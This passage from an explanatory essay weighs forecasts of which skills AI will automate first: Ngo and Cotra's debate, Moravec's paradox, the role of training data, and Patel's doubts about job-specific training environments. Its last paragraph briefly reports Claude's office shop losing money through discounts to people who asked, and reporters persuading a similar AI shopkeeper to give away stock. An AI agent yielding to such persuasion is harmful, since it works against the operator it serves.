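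He also questions whether running a company successfully is a fixed skill that a developer could train. Success means doing better than competitors, so if every company has the same AI, none gains an advantage. Cotra accepted this, but replied that people might still be unable to compete unless they let AI make the decisions. The objection also makes the shortage of data in Ngo's example worse, because records of how executives succeeded against human rivals may be a poor guide to competing with companies that use AI.

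### Moravec's paradox

Another kind of forecast uses evolution to predict which skills will be hard to automate. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and underestimate how complicated they are. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. If he is right, older human skills should take longer to automate.

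In his 2020 report, Ngo used the paradox to suggest that AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than AI with humanlike goals and desires, which are much older than science. Ngo, Gleave, Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how much weight to give such forecasts. The main difficulty is that Moravec was writing when programmers had to spell out most skills as rules. Programmers struggle to write rules for a skill that nobody can consciously describe, but a neural network can learn such a skill from examples, so the supply of examples may matter more than the skill's age.

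Both explanations predict that programming will be easier to automate than folding laundry, since programming is recent and well recorded. Skills that are old but well recorded, or recent but poorly recorded, can help distinguish the two explanations.

| Skill | Age | Training data | Progress in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Ancient | Plentiful | Strong by the mid-2010s |
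| Folding laundry in an unfamiliar home | Mostly ancient | Scarce | Still difficult |
| Competition mathematics | Recent | Plentiful | Gold-medal standard in 2025 |
| Running a large company for years | Partly recent | Scarce | Not demonstrated |

The supply of data fits all four rows of this rough comparison. A skill's evolutionary age alone would have put mathematics well ahead of object recognition. Age could still matter indirectly, because people rarely write down what they do without thinking, such as how hard they grip a plate, so the oldest skills often leave the least text to learn from.

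Robotics also shows how much people bring to a new task. Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control after very little training. The machinery is therefore good enough for many jobs, but it lacks a learner with something like human experience of objects. For now, companies send people into large numbers of homes to collect data.

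### What happened to Ngo's expectations

Ngo expected the task-based approach to master driving first, and so far he appears to have been right. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. In 2025 the company's researchers reported that the taxis had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same miles, though the comparison covers only the places where Waymo operates. The taxis use systems designed and trained for driving, rather than general systems that learned to drive in a few weeks.

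His suggestion that the same approach might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics is harder to judge. The strongest systems were language models that learned all three subjects in pretraining and were then trained intensively on some of them. His spectrum allows for this combination of the two approaches, but he had described the two as competing.

Ngo also said he would be surprised if AI became strong at coding and mathematics before agentic AGI existed, meaning a general system that pursues goals over long periods. AI has largely developed in that order. Besides the results in competition mathematics, METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of a set of mainly software tasks that take skilled people 16 hours or more, though it warned that its tests can't measure longer tasks reliably. But few people would say that the same systems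 can take over any given office job.

One could reply that models which work alone for hours *are* agentic, and that the order depends on how strictly we define AGI. Still, Cotra's prediction of specialised coders with weaker general learning has done better. A system evidently doesn't need the full range of human skills to excel at mathematics or programming, so success in these two fields is weaker evidence of success elsewhere, as one would expect from Garfinkel's objection to the term "human-level".

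Ngo's most important expectation was that the generalisation-based approach would be the first to produce a good AI chief executive. This remains untested because neither approach has produced one.

### Are job-specific training environments a bad sign?

AI companies now buy practice environments in which models learn, for example, to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. In December 2025 Patel argued that this spending is evidence about how well models transfer what they learn to new tasks. People don't rehearse every program they might use at work. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, most of these environments are pointless, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

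Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day, so nobody would build a training programme for each one. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the expert examples that companies spend billions of dollars on to the rules that specialists supplied by hand for the expert systems of earlier decades.

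Patel considers two replies. The first is that teaching a common skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other widely used tools but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. The second is that companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn better. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so companies that teach such skills must expect weak transfer.

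A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* answered that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research enough to fit 5 to 15 years of progress into 1 to 3. The reader thought that practice in enough different environments might give models general skill at taking actions, much as pretraining gave them common sense. The reader also extended Gleave's idea, proposing that thousands of copies of a model could notice a missing skill, build an environment for it and train on the results. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster. But it could not learn to win a war this way, because it can't practise in 1,000 different wars, and much the same is true of a chief executive's largest decisions.

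Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already replied to Patel's earlier post about continual learning, on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also gave a calculation that shows how large the difference in efficiency is. By his estimate, a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and companies would soon use 10<sup>27</sup> for a single training run:

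10<sup>27</sup> / (3 × 10<sup>23</sup>) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

He argued that if models learned as much from a given amount of computation as the best human learners do, developers would already have enough computing power to build vastly superhuman systems.

Patel is right that the environments show a difference between models and people, but people also train for particular jobs, as surgeons do for years. The difference lies more in small tasks, such as recognising one laboratory's cells or using a new accounting program, which people pick up in hours or days. The spending also doesn't show whether companies are building many environments because transfer is weak, as Patel thinks, or because they hope that enough variety will make it strong, as Cotra thinks.

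There is still little evidence of how well models do work far from their training. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it was trained on similar ones. In 2025 Anthropic ran a more realistic but very small experiment, in which Claude managed a shop in the company's San Francisco office, including choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost and giving discounts to people who asked. In December Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money after the company switched to newer models, gave them better tools and required them to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. That month, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away its stock,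 including a PlayStation.
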